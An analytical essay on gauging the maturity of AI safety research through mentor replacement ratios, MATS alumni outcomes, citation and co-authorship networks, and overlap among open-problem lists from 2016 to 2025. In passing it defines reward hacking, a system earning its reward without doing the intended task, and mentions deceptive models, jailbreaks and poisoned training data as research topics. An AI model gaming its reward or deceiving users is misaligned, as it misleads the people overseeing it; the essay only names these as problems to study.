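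The more informative number is how many people become independent researchers, who set their own questions and can supervise others. In a discussion of academic careers, van den Besselaar and Sandström (2019), in *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data*, likewise define independence as the freedom to choose a problem and the best way to address it. Someone can be independent and still work in a team. Three things can be observed from outside:

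- The researcher leads a project. In academia, one sign is a paper without the former supervisor among its authors. The European Research Council uses this test for its grants to young scientists, but applicants can pass it simply by leaving the supervisor off a paper.
- The researcher holds funding. This may be a grant or, inside a company, control over a budget for staff and computing. It is a useful sign rather than a requirement, since many independent scientists share a larger group's money.
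- The researcher supervises others. The Karolinska Institute, a Swedish medical university, accepts supervision of a doctoral student as evidence of independence.

Van den Besselaar and Sandström also propose using publications to measure a researcher's independence. They check whether the former supervisor is still central to the researcher's co-author network, and whether the researcher has moved on to topics the supervisor does not study. They accept that the network measure fails in fields where everyone signs every paper. It would have the same problem with AI company reports with dozens of authors.

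In AI safety, "independent researcher" often means a person without an employer, but here it means someone who can do research without much guidance. The head of a company's research team is independent in this sense, while a recent trainee living on a six-month grant may not be.

The rate at which researchers become independent tracks the causes of rising returns more closely than a head count does. A shortage of mentors holds back a young field, and it eases when a larger share of newcomers learns to supervise, or when they learn faster. A head count can double without either change, and the newcomers may then worsen the shortage by taking up the time of the few people who can guide them.

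### The replacement ratio

Whether a field can produce its own mentors depends on three quantities:

replacement ratio = trainees per mentor per year × chance of independence × years of mentoring

In a hypothetical example, a mentor who takes 2 trainees a year for 10 years, each with a 0.1 chance of becoming independent, produces on average 2 × 10 × 0.1 = 2 independent researchers. If they all become mentors, each generation of mentors is twice as large as the last. If each mentor produces fewer than one new mentor on average, the number of mentors shrinks unless experienced people join from other fields.

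| Case | Trainees per year | Chance of independence | Years of mentoring | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 0.10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Each trainee needs two years of supervision instead of one | 1 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Mentors are short, so each takes twice as many and gives them less time | 4 | 0.04 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Mentors stop after four years | 2 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.8 |

In the second row, the mentor has room for two people at a time. If each stays twice as long, only one place opens each year, and the field produces just enough new mentors to replace the current ones. The third row depends on how much reduced attention lowers trainees' chance of independence. If that chance had fallen only to 0.06, taking on more trainees would have raised the ratio to 2.4.

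The time between starting as a trainee and becoming a mentor also matters, even if the ratio stays at 2. With a three-year gap, the number of mentors eventually grows by about 9.5 percent a year, compared with less than 7 percent for a six-year gap. If the head count meanwhile grew at the fitted 21 percent a year, the number of people per mentor would rise by about 65 percent in five years, even with the shorter gap.

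University research has a similar measure, based on the reproductive number in epidemiology. Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024) calculated it for American engineering in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*. They divided the number of doctoral graduates each year by the number of professors, then multiplied by a career length of 20 years. At the average rate from 2006 to 2021, a professor would produce 8.1 graduates over a career. If the number of professorships stays constant, only one of those graduates, or 12.4 percent, can become a professor.

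This number counts everyone a professor trains, whereas the replacement ratio counts only those who become independent. In a field with a fixed number of posts, vacancies would hold the replacement ratio at 1 however good the training was. The science magazine Discover adds that many graduates never wanted a professorship. Some AI safety trainees also choose other work, which lowers the measured chance of independence but doesn't show that their training failed.

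### Where trainees go

The best-documented training programme in AI safety is MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for about three months. MATS had 60 fellows and 15 mentors in summer 2023, and 63 fellows and 20 mentors the following winter. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest cohort to date. Over three years, the number of fellows doubled and the number of mentors rose nearly sevenfold, so the number of fellows per mentor fell from 4 to 1.2.

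Several groups have tried to find out what such trainees do afterwards. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and in the third quarter of 2025 it surveyed a wider range of cohorts. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, searched LinkedIn for participants in nine fellowships, including MATS. The organisers of an introductory course on AI safety looked up everyone who took part in 2022.

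| Group | People covered | Time since training | Share in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72, a 46% response | about 6 months to 2 years | 78% |
| MATS survey, 2025 | 106 with usable cohort data | weeks to 2 years | 83–100%, depending on cohort |
| Clay's nine fellowships | 647 | none to several years | about 80% |
| Introductory course, 2022 | 342 | about 2 years | 36% |

The 78 percent in the 2024 survey consists of 49 percent who were employed or interning in alignment and 29 percent who did alignment research on their own. The 46 percent response rate implies about 157 alumni. If everyone who didn't answer had left the field, the share of all alumni working in alignment would be 36 percent, and if they had all stayed, it would be 90 percent. The true share is probably nearer the top of that range, since many people who ignore a survey are busy, but the survey alone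 can't show this.

The 2025 figures are less reliable than they look. MATS warns that satisfied and successful alumni were more likely to respond. Its written summary also gives the share at safety organisations as 50 to 80 percent or more, well below the share in its table. For one cohort of 18 respondents, the table lists 94 percent at safety organisations and 100 percent at leading AI companies. Nearly everyone would have to be in both categories, which suggests a problem with how the responses were categorised.

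Clay's sample includes people still in a fellowship, who are in the field by definition. It also leaves out anyone who didn't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which may exclude people who later changed careers. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and calls the 80 percent figure directional. Another 11 percent of the sample did a second fellowship, so some of those who stayed in the field were still training.

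MATS has also published a figure of 80 percent for alumni who finished before 2025. It repeated the figure in a 2026 call for applications, but the figure still covers only that group, so it doesn't show whether later fellows have stayed.

The introductory course has a much lower share but better evidence of change. Its organisers checked all 342 participants and found that only 18 had worked on AI safety when the course accepted them, compared with 123 (36 percent) two years later. Most of the additional 105 had already wanted such a career, and the organisers thought the course mainly got them there sooner. The gap between 36 and 80 percent is weak evidence of which programme trains people better, because MATS received about 2,200 applications for its 120 places in 2026, and people who pass a selection that strict might well have stayed in the field without the programme.

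### From staying in the field to independence

A person can stay in AI safety for years without becoming independent, so the 80 percent figure cannot be used to calculate the replacement ratio. The table gives no share for people who now mentor others. There are individual examples, such as Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, whom MATS lists as both an alumnus and a mentor.

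MATS reports that 10 percent of its pre-2025 alumni co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. This is the closest substitute for a direct measure of how many become independent. Founders usually choose their own direction, control money and supervise staff, but some may run a business rather than research, and other alumni may lead research teams without having founded anything. Ten percent is therefore a rough guess at the chance of becoming independent within a few years, and it happens to match the figure in the invented example.

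MATS runs about two cohorts a year, so a mentor who took part in both would have about 2.4 fellows a year at the 2026 level. If each fellow has a 10 percent chance of becoming independent, the mentor would take just over four years to produce one independent researcher as a replacement. At the 2023 level of 4 fellows per mentor in each cohort, it would have taken a little over one year. The fall in fellows per mentor reduces the number of independent researchers each mentor produces by 70 percent, unless closer supervision has raised the chance of independence, which nobody knows yet. The calculation leaves out the doctoral students and employees whom the same mentors train elsewhere.

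MATS's own training may not have produced the new mentors either. A sevenfold rise in three years is very fast if people need several years to learn to supervise. Many of the new mentors were probably already experienced researchers, some from other parts of machine learning. The replacement ratio doesn't count such arrivals, although they can end a mentor shortage much faster than training can.

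Alumni who now hold their own funding would be another sign of independence. In the 2025 survey, 18 of the 20 respondents from the summer 2023 and following winter cohorts had received funding since the programme, compared with 7 of 33 from the summer 2025 cohort. The summer 2025 fellows had barely finished, so the gap mainly reflects their shorter follow-up time and does not show that newer fellows are less able. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* adds that outcomes also differ between cohorts because different people apply.

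### A shortage of mentors or a shortage of posts

A low rate of independence could mean either that a field is pre-threshold and newcomers cannot find anyone to train them, or that it is saturating and trained people who are ready to lead cannot find posts or money. Engineering looks more like the second case, since the estimated chance of a professorship fell from 18.5 percent in 2006 to 10.9 percent in 2014 and then levelled off. However, a fixed number of posts is a sign of saturation only if funders have good reason not to create more.

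In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them, even where money was available. Organisations therefore hired mostly people who could already work with little guidance. Some large employers had the capacity to train more people, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them from hiring. The report summarises impressions, and MATS has an interest in finding that the field needs more training, but the interviewees had direct experience of hiring.

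For summer 2025, MATS received applications from 115 prospective mentors and used 57. It may have found so many because guiding a fellow for ten weeks is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years. Some applicants may not have been suitable. The interviewees also said that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

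Any field that grows quickly will have more beginners than its experienced people can easily train, even if its returns are already rising steeply, so a shortage of supervisors doesn't prove that AI safety is still in its pre-threshold phase. The shortage does mean that one more person who can supervise is probably worth much more than one more beginner, particularly if AI systems take over the routine work that beginners now do.

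How the shortage of mentors changes over time would be more informative than its present size. Programmes could trace every former trainee one, three and five years after training, including those who don't answer surveys, and record whether each leads a project, controls funding or supervises anyone. If later cohorts reached independence sooner after training than earlier ones did, the shortage would be easing. MATS's first cohort trained in the winter of 2021–22, so the first five-year results could be ready in 2027.

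## Whether alignment papers build on earlier results

Newcomers can achieve more if they have earlier results to build on. Cumulative building means that researchers could not have done their new work without earlier results in their field. In the pre-threshold phase there is little to build on, so cumulative building should become more common as a field approaches its accelerating phase. It does not distinguish the accelerating phase from the saturating one, because researchers who make small changes to standard experiments also depend on earlier work.

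### References that stay within the field

The simplest measure is the share of a field's references that go to other papers in the same field. This share tends to rise as a field grows, because its authors have more of their own literature to cite. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* corrects for size by comparing the number of citations within a subfield with the number expected if authors cited at random. Computer vision papers cite one another about 5.3 times as often as they would by chance, and natural language processing papers about 4.6 times. The study suggests that computer vision researchers quickly settled on a standard way of working, so most of the papers they need come from their own subfield.

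The corrected ratio also depends on the size of the field. Suppose alignment papers make up 1 percent of the AI literature and receive 20 percent of the references in new alignment papers, a ratio of 20. Some years later they make up 5 percent of the literature and receive 40 percent of the references. Their share of references has doubled, but the ratio has fallen to 8. The highest possible ratio, reached if alignment papers cited only each other, has also fallen, from 100 to 20. Comparing alignment's ratio with that of a subfield as large as computer vision would therefore be misleading, and anyone using the ratio should also report the plain share.

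### Chains of papers and the main path

Neither number shows whether results accumulate. If five papers all cite the same founding paper, there are five references within the field, and the longest chain contains two papers. If the first of the five cites the founding paper and each later one cites the paper before it, there are still five references, but the longest chain contains six papers.

Main-path analysis looks for the most important chain in a citation network. Take six invented papers:

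- A describes a way in which a model could deceive its users.
- B cites A and introduces a test for this deception.
- C cites A and B, and uses the test to train a detector.
- D cites C and improves the detector.
- E is a policy survey that cites A.
- F cites D and installs the detector in a commercial system.

The analysis starts from papers that cite none of the others (here only A) and follows the citations forward to papers that none of the others cite (E and F). There are three routes: A–E, A–C–D–F and A–B–C–D–F. The analysis then counts how many routes use each citation.

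| Citation | Routes that use it |
|---|---|
| B cites A | 1 |
| C cites A | 1 |
| C cites B | 1 |
| D cites C | 2 |
| F cites D | 2 |
| E cites A | 1 |

The main path is the route with the highest total. A–B–C–D–F scores 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6, A–C–D–F scores 5 and A–E scores 1. A is the most cited paper, with three citations, while C and D have one each. A ranking by citations would not show that every route to F passes through C and D.

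The count for a citation is the number of routes that reach the cited paper multiplied by the number that lead onward from the citing paper, so the routes in a large network don't have to be listed. Two routes reach C and one leads onward from D, so the count for "D cites C" is 2 × 1 = 2.

Surveys can distort the result. If the survey E cited all four earlier papers and F cited both D and E, six of the eight routes would end with F's citation of E. The main path would then run through E, although E contains no new research. An analyst should remove surveys before tracing the main path.

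Any network of papers that cite earlier papers has a main path, so finding one is not evidence that later papers build on earlier results. The longest citation chain also tends to grow as a field ages. A fair test would be to shuffle the citations at random, keeping each paper's date and number of references, and check whether the real chains are longer than the shuffled ones.

### Reuse and passing mention

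All these measures count every citation as a sign of dependence. If D cites C only in its introduction and its detector was developed independently, the link between them should be removed, which shortens the longest chain from five papers to three.

Someone therefore has to read the citing papers, and language models have made this much easier. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined how AI safety and AI ethics papers treat each other's field. Of the 3,555 papers collected, a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the 3,536 with available full text. It scored each paper's engagement with the other field from 1 (no mention) to 4 (the central topic), with 2 for a passing citation, and gave a second score for how far the paper combined the two fields' ideas. On these scores, 95.4 percent of the papers counted as disengaged from the other field. Some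 disengagement is to be expected, since a paper on deceptive models may have no reason to discuss biased hiring software.

A similar scale could measure how much alignment papers build on earlier ones. It might run from mentioning an earlier paper, to comparing results with it, to using its data or method. The highest score would be for a paper whose main result could not have been obtained without the earlier paper. People would need to check a sample of the model's scores, because authors sometimes cite a paper out of politeness and leave out one they relied on.

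Building on a result is also risky if nobody has checked it. A pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) looked for signs of good scientific practice in alignment papers and found no independent verification in any of them. A larger study is due to cover at least 30 papers. But a new paper seldom includes an outside check of its results, so it would be more useful to know how often later researchers replicated them.

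### Citation clusters in 2022

Citation data on AI safety exist for an earlier period. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of the world's research literature made by ETO's parent organisation, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The map grouped papers into clusters based on which papers cited which. They looked for clusters in interpretability, robustness and reward learning. Robustness research tries to stop AI systems failing in unusual conditions or under attack. In reward learning, a system works out what people want from their behaviour or feedback, so nobody has to write down the goal.

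They began with 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of papers used safety keywords and at least half were about AI. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13. They then judged random samples of titles and abstracts and dropped clusters in which less than 40 percent of the papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

| Area | Main topic of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
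|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples and tampering with training data | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots learning from people, mostly by imitation | 2,252 | 68% |
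| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour and feedback | 1,352 | 56% or 81% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 59% or 62% |

Toner and Acharya give two different estimates for each of the last two clusters, in separate tables. Each estimate's margin of error, about 10 points either way, is too small to explain the gap between 56 and 81 percent.

The robustness clusters had almost no papers before 2014. They grew slowly from about 2015 and very quickly from about 2017, after two papers had introduced adversarial examples. Interpretability also grew rapidly in the second half of the 2010s. Reward learning started from a larger base and grew more steadily. Its three most-cited works date from 2000, 2004 and 2009.

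The largest cluster is the best sign of a connected literature. The clustering used only citations, yet nearly all 4,406 papers in this cluster are about adversarial examples, so researchers on that topic must have cited one another heavily. That doesn't prove they depended on one another's results. One of the two founding papers had more than 6,000 citations, many of which could be passing mentions. Toner and Acharya also wondered whether the prestige of adversarial examples had drawn people away from related problems. If so, the field could have produced a long chain of papers on one topic while neglecting related ones.

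The clusters formed around techniques. Much of the reward learning work seemed intended to make robots more responsive, and Toner and Acharya found it an awkward fit for AI safety. Papers about AI risk were mostly in another cluster of 1,268 works, the most cited of which was Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*. The citation data of the time showed no single alignment literature.

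Tracking these clusters to the present would be difficult. CSET rebuilt the map in August 2021, before Toner and Acharya had published, and the eight clusters now have only approximate matches. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the current map groups papers by similar wording as well as by citations, so two papers can share a cluster even if neither builds on the other. The map also shows the literature at one point in time and doesn't record how clusters split or merged.

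### Who works with whom at twelve conferences

The largest network study of AI safety since then uses co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller studied whether people who work on AI safety collaborate with those who work on AI ethics, which covers present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. They chose co-authorship over citations because it shows direct collaboration, while the meaning of a citation is less certain. Their search of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 produced 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both.

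One co-authorship study found that 83.1 percent of ties between authors stayed within one community. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. These three percentages are exactly consistent if every tie counts as safety–safety, ethics–ethics or mixed, with no separate category for authors who do both kinds of work. On that reading, about 51 percent of ties would stay within one community if people chose co-authors without regard to field, so the preference for co-authors from the same community is strong.

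However, part of the 83.1 percent figure for internal ties comes from the method. An author's label depends on the keywords in their papers, including joint ones. When two people write a safety paper together, both move towards the safety label, which makes their tie more likely to count as internal. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but shuffling also removes this built-in similarity, so the test can't measure how much of the figure the similarity explains.

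The paper's abstract reports that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the safety and ethics communities. The underlying results are about authors rather than papers. They show how many of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers pass through the people with the most co-authors.

| Authors with the most co-authors | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Ties rearranged at random |
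|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The top 5 percent account for almost as many of the connections when the labels are random, so the concentration mostly reflects a few people having very many co-authors and has little to do with a divide between safety and ethics.

Distances between authors also suggest a milder separation than the 83.1 percent figure does. Roytburg and Miller report that 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent if labels were random. The figure is 23.6 percent for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0 percent for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

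None of this measures whether safety papers build on earlier safety papers, because researchers can use each other's results without writing a paper together. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) mistakenly describes the study as an investigation of citation patterns and says it found "citation homophily", a tendency to cite one's own community, but the study has no citation data.

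### Authors with a single paper

Only 4,564 of the 20,690 authors, or 22 percent, had two or more papers in the collection, and the network measures cover only them. The other 78 percent did not necessarily leave the field after one paper. Almost half the papers date from 2024 or 2025, so many authors had little time to publish a second, and the 2025 data lack papers from ICML and NeurIPS. Authors who moved to a company, or began publishing on a forum or in a journal, would also appear to have left. The count also combines safety and ethics research.

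Authors with only one paper are also common in every field. In the classic form of Lotka's law, the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n², so 61 percent have exactly one. The 78 percent is higher, as expected for a short record of a growing field.

The number does show that most contributors to these papers had not yet built on their own work at the same conferences. To measure retention, one could take everyone whose first safety paper appeared in 2020 or 2021, check how many published another within three years, and compare them with other machine learning authors at the same conferences.

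### The missing citation study

Nobody seems to have published a citation network of alignment research. The team that classified papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS lists one as possible future work. Two other projects came close to producing one.

*What holds AI safety together*, by a group of social science doctoral students, maps co-authorship in 200 hand-picked safety papers from 2015 to 2025. More than 95 percent of the 1,815 authors belong to one giant component, but this was likely because the list consists of papers the field already regards as central. The students considered adding citations but left them out because they found the meaning of a citation too ambiguous and knew of no convincing way to compare citation counts for papers of different ages.

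Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected 707 alignment preprints and 1,679 other preprints that these cite. Their data contains much of what a citation study would need, but they used it to train a program to tell the two groups apart by title and abstract. Given one paper from each group, the program would rate the alignment paper higher about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The boundary of alignment research is therefore blurred, and the share of alignment papers' references that fall within the field would depend heavily on where someone drew that boundary.

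There are no published figures for how this share has changed, how chains of alignment papers compare in length with those in other fields, or how many citations involve reuse. Claims that alignment research has or hasn't become cumulative rest on the impressions of people in the field.

### Forum posts and company reports

A citation study could miss much of the literature, as conference counts do. Alongside the 707 preprints, Kirchner and colleagues found 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum, while applied work appeared mostly as preprints. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) notes that companies such as OpenAI publish mostly through their own channels, outside AI conferences.

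Documents missing from the database break chains. If C in the invented network were a missing forum post, only the links A–B, A–E and D–F would remain, and the longest chain would fall from five papers to two. These gaps usually make a field look less cumulative than it is, so long chains would still be good evidence that papers build on earlier results, but short chains would be only weak evidence that they don't.

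Better collection would solve part of the problem. The study of company funding starts with conference papers and follows their references two steps, so it includes company reports that a list of conference papers would miss. Forum authors usually link to the posts they discuss, so a program could count those links as citations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to their collection of peer-reviewed safety papers.

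If forum authors switched to publishing at conferences, paper counts would rise and the recorded chains of results building on earlier ones would become more complete. An analyst would therefore have to cover the same kinds of source in every year.

### Building on general machine learning

Safety researchers often have good reason to build on work from outside their field. An interpretability researcher, for example, needs a model that someone else designed and software to run it. Toner and Acharya excluded a cluster on language processing because only about 16 percent of its papers seemed relevant, although some of them studied how models represent language. In such cases, a low share of references within the field may mean only that researchers are using the best tools available.

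A paper with 40 references to machine learning and one to an alignment result may depend completely on that one, so it is best not to judge papers by the proportion of their references that cite alignment work. Readers could instead record whether each paper has at least one indispensable source in alignment and, separately, at least one in general machine learning.

When alignment papers build on earlier alignment papers, today's work makes later work more productive, which is a cause of rising returns. Alignment researchers may still become more productive every year if their papers build only on machine learning research, but the improvement would come from outside the field, and hiring more alignment researchers now would do little to help the next group.

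## Agreement on the open problems of AI safety

Researchers can divide up work and use one another's results more easily if they agree on which problems matter and what would count as a solution. Many people in the field call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has no such agreement yet. If they are right, alignment may still be in its pre-threshold phase, and growing agreement would be a sign that it was leaving that phase.

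### Science before and after a paradigm

The term comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. For Kuhn, a paradigm starts from a past achievement that gives later researchers their theories, methods and questions, as Newton's *Principia* did for classical physics. *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (Evans, Gomez and McFarland, 2016) summarises his view of fields without a paradigm: competing schools argue over the foundations, which slows progress. Because the schools have no common goal, it is also hard to tell how much progress anyone has made, and authors have to defend their basic assumptions again in every publication.

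Once a field has a paradigm, its researchers can do what Kuhn called normal science, which he compared to solving puzzles. They expect each puzzle to have a solution and know roughly what one would look like. At first, they ignore or explain away results that don't fit the paradigm. If enough troublesome results accumulate, the field enters a crisis and may adopt a new paradigm.

Kuhn's account fits the early part of a returns curve, though he did not draw one. While a field consists of rival schools, a newcomer's result is useful mainly to one school. After the schools unite, the whole field can use each result, so each is worth more. A crisis would resemble the saturating phase, and a new paradigm could start another S-curve.

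The sociologist Randall Collins argued in 1994 that discovery also produces agreement, because new instruments revealed phenomena so quickly that scientists gained more from looking for new ones than from arguing about those already found. If he is right, agreement in alignment will come largely from better tools and results, and persuading everyone at a conference to sign a list of priorities will do little to raise returns. Agreement could still be a useful indicator, because it would tend to appear at about the same time as rising returns.

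### The dispute over "pre-paradigmatic"

The best argument for the label is that alignment researchers disagree about what their experiments show. In most sciences, rival theories make different predictions and experiments eventually decide between them. Rival approaches to alignment may differ mainly in their predictions about systems that nobody has built. At the extremes, one researcher thinks methods that work on today's models will probably work on much more capable ones, while another thinks success today is no evidence of that. They could watch the same successful experiment and disagree about whether the field had made progress. More capable models make some of these predictions testable each year, but the most important ones are about systems that nobody can build yet.

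Critics of the label object that Kuhn wrote about sciences of discovery, such as physics, in which people can disagree even about what it means to explain something. AI safety aims to engineer a very capable system that is good for people. On this view, safety researchers mostly agree on the goal but are unsure how to reach it, so they don't need a paradigm before they can work together.

This is a fair objection, but the shared goal is rather vague. Two researchers can both want a system that is good for people and still disagree about whether passing a particular test brings them closer to that goal. Sharing the goal helps them combine their work only if they also agree on how to recognise progress towards it.

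Another objection is that theories of AI agents may turn out more like biology than physics, with many mechanisms and few elegant laws. Much of the useful work would then come after researchers shared a rough picture of how the systems work. The field could pass its threshold without ever having a founding achievement in Kuhn's sense, such as Newton's *Principia*.

Some people who accept the label warn against settling on a paradigm too early, because doing so could lock in bad assumptions. One proposal is to look for agreement separately on what kind of AI system to expect, what counts as good behaviour, and how to get such a system to behave well. This is more useful than a single label because researchers may agree on one of these and not the others. Subagendas may also differ, and some people think interpretability is closer to having a paradigm than alignment as a whole.

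### Problem lists from 2016 to 2025

Published lists of open problems are the most direct record of what researchers think the field should work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, names five:

- avoiding negative side effects
- avoiding reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to earn its reward without doing the intended task
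- scalable oversight, or supervising a system when people can check only a small part of its work
- safe exploration, or trying new actions without causing damage
- robustness to distributional shift, or behaving well in situations unlike those in training

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, lists four open problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. External safety covers dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks.

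*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), by Usman Anwar and about 40 co-authors, lists 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference with more than 100 participants. It sorts research into three broad areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use.

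| Concern | 2016 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving systems the right goals | Side effects, reward hacking | Alignment | Unclear values, limits of fine-tuning | Specification |
| Unusual or hostile conditions | Distributional shift | Robustness | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | Robustness |
| Checking what systems do | Scalable oversight | Monitoring | Evaluation, interpretability | Monitoring and control |
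| Trying new actions safely | Safe exploration | – | – | – |
| Misuse and effects on society | – | External safety | Misuse, governance, economic disruption | Resilience of society |

The first three concerns have lasted from 2016 to 2025. Safe exploration no longer has its own entry, probably because the technology changed. The 2016 list used a cleaning robot as its running example, and a robot that learns by trial and error can break things while it learns. The 2024 list is about language models, which learn mostly from text. Changes in the lists are therefore only weak evidence that researchers are confused about their priorities.

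The persistence of the same problems across lists is also hard to interpret. It could mean that researchers recognised the right problems early, or that they have not solved them. In a field doing normal science, one would expect some problems to drop off the lists because they had been solved, and others to be stated more precisely.

### How much two lists overlap

A simple measure of agreement between two lists is

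overlap = items on both lists / all distinct items on either list

The measure of agreement is 1 if the lists of open problems are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. It depends heavily on how finely someone divides the problems, as the 2016 and 2021 lists show.

| How the problems are divided | Items in 2016 | Items in 2021 | Shared | Distinct | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad aims | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
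| Published headings | 5 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 0.13 |
| Research directions under the 2021 headings | 5 | 11 | 3 | 13 | 0.23 |

In the first row, the 2016 list's side effects, reward hacking and oversight count as alignment, while safe exploration and distributional shift count as robustness. The 2021 list includes both aims and adds monitoring and external safety. In the second row, only robustness appears on both lists by name. The third row splits the four 2021 headings into about eleven narrower directions. Three of these have a fairly close match on the 2016 list: rare and extreme situations (distributional shift), measures of success that a system can exploit (reward hacking), and unintended consequences (side effects).

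None of these three numbers is the correct one, and another reader might match the items differently. If the lists were compared at the level of individual experiments, overlap would be close to zero even in physics. Anyone tracking overlap over time should therefore fix the level of detail in advance, have several people match the items separately, and apply the same rules to lists from an established field.

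Differences in list length also limit how high the overlap can be. Even if all five problems from 2016 were among the 18 challenges from 2024, the overlap would be only 5/18, or 0.28. For lists of very different lengths, the share of the shorter list that appears in the longer one is more informative. By the matching in the third row, three of the five problems from 2016 reappeared in 2021.

Even an accurate low score would not show that a field is immature. The sociologist Stephen Cole looked for differences in agreement between "hard" and "soft" sciences. According to Evans and colleagues, he found evidence of agreement in the core knowledge that undergraduate textbooks teach, but few differences between disciplines at the research frontier, where he examined reviewers' judgements and citations. Open problems are at the frontier by definition. It might be more revealing to check whether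 introductory alignment courses teach the same established results.

### Agreement without independent judgement

Some of the lists may overlap because the same people helped write them. Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote both the 2016 and 2021 lists, and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both the 2024 survey and the Singapore Consensus. Later authors had also read the earlier lists. The similarity of the four lists is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if four groups had reached the same conclusions separately.

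Funders can create agreement too. If a large funder asks for proposals on scalable oversight, more people will work on it, and the next survey will reasonably describe it as a major research area, which partly reflects the funder's opinion. Reputation can also create agreement. Nobody can yet test alignment methods on the most capable systems they are meant for, so researchers rely partly on the judgement of people they respect, and a few people's views can spread through the whole field.

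Vague wording makes agreement look broader than it is. Two people may both put "oversight" at the top of their lists of open problems when one wants AI systems to criticise each other's answers and the other wants software that stops an agent from deleting files. Conference statements are especially likely to be vague, because broad wording is easier for everyone to sign.

In a better test, researchers would list the five problems they consider most important before seeing anyone else's list, and describe a result that would solve each one. The organisers could then compare pairs of researchers who share an employer, funder or former supervisor with pairs who share none of these. If only the connected pairs agreed, their agreement would probably come from those connections. The results would also depend on who was asked, since safety and ethics authors mostly publish within their own communities.

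Another check would be to collect the results from five years ago that researchers now regard as real progress and see how highly the field rated them at the time. If early ratings predicted later ones, researchers would at least have a stable idea of what counts as progress, although they could all be wrong in the same way.

### Divisions in citation networks

Citations offer a way to look for agreement without asking anyone. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, developed a method that begins with the papers on one claim, such as whether smoking causes cancer. The citations between them form a network, and an algorithm looks for communities, meaning groups of papers that mostly cite one another. The strength of these divisions is the network's modularity:

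modularity = share of citations inside communities − share expected by chance

Suppose the papers form two equal camps, so that half of all citations would stay inside a camp by chance. If 90 percent actually stay inside, modularity is 0.4. If that share later falls to 60 percent, modularity is 0.1. *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (adams and Light, 2015) explains that the method treats a fall in modularity to a lasting low level as a sign of consensus. The idea is that authors stop taking sides once they regard a question as closed.

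The project first tested the method on claims whose outcome was already known. Its summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, mentions six, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. As scientists came to agree, the network's divisions became less important. The project also looked at two claims still in dispute: that mobile phones cause cancer and that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

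In *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman (2012) found that climate research moved in a spiral, in which answers quickly led to new questions, while smoking research in the 1950s cycled through the same questions. Research on vaccines and autism stayed flat, which they attribute to scientists answering irrelevant criticism from outside. A loud public controversy therefore does not necessarily mean that researchers disagree, and this could well apply to AI.

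Adams and Light later applied the method to research on the children of same-sex couples. The citation network indicated that researchers had agreed since early in the century that these children do no better or worse than others. During a 2013 case about same-sex marriage, however, a US Supreme Court justice said that sociologists disagreed considerably on the question.

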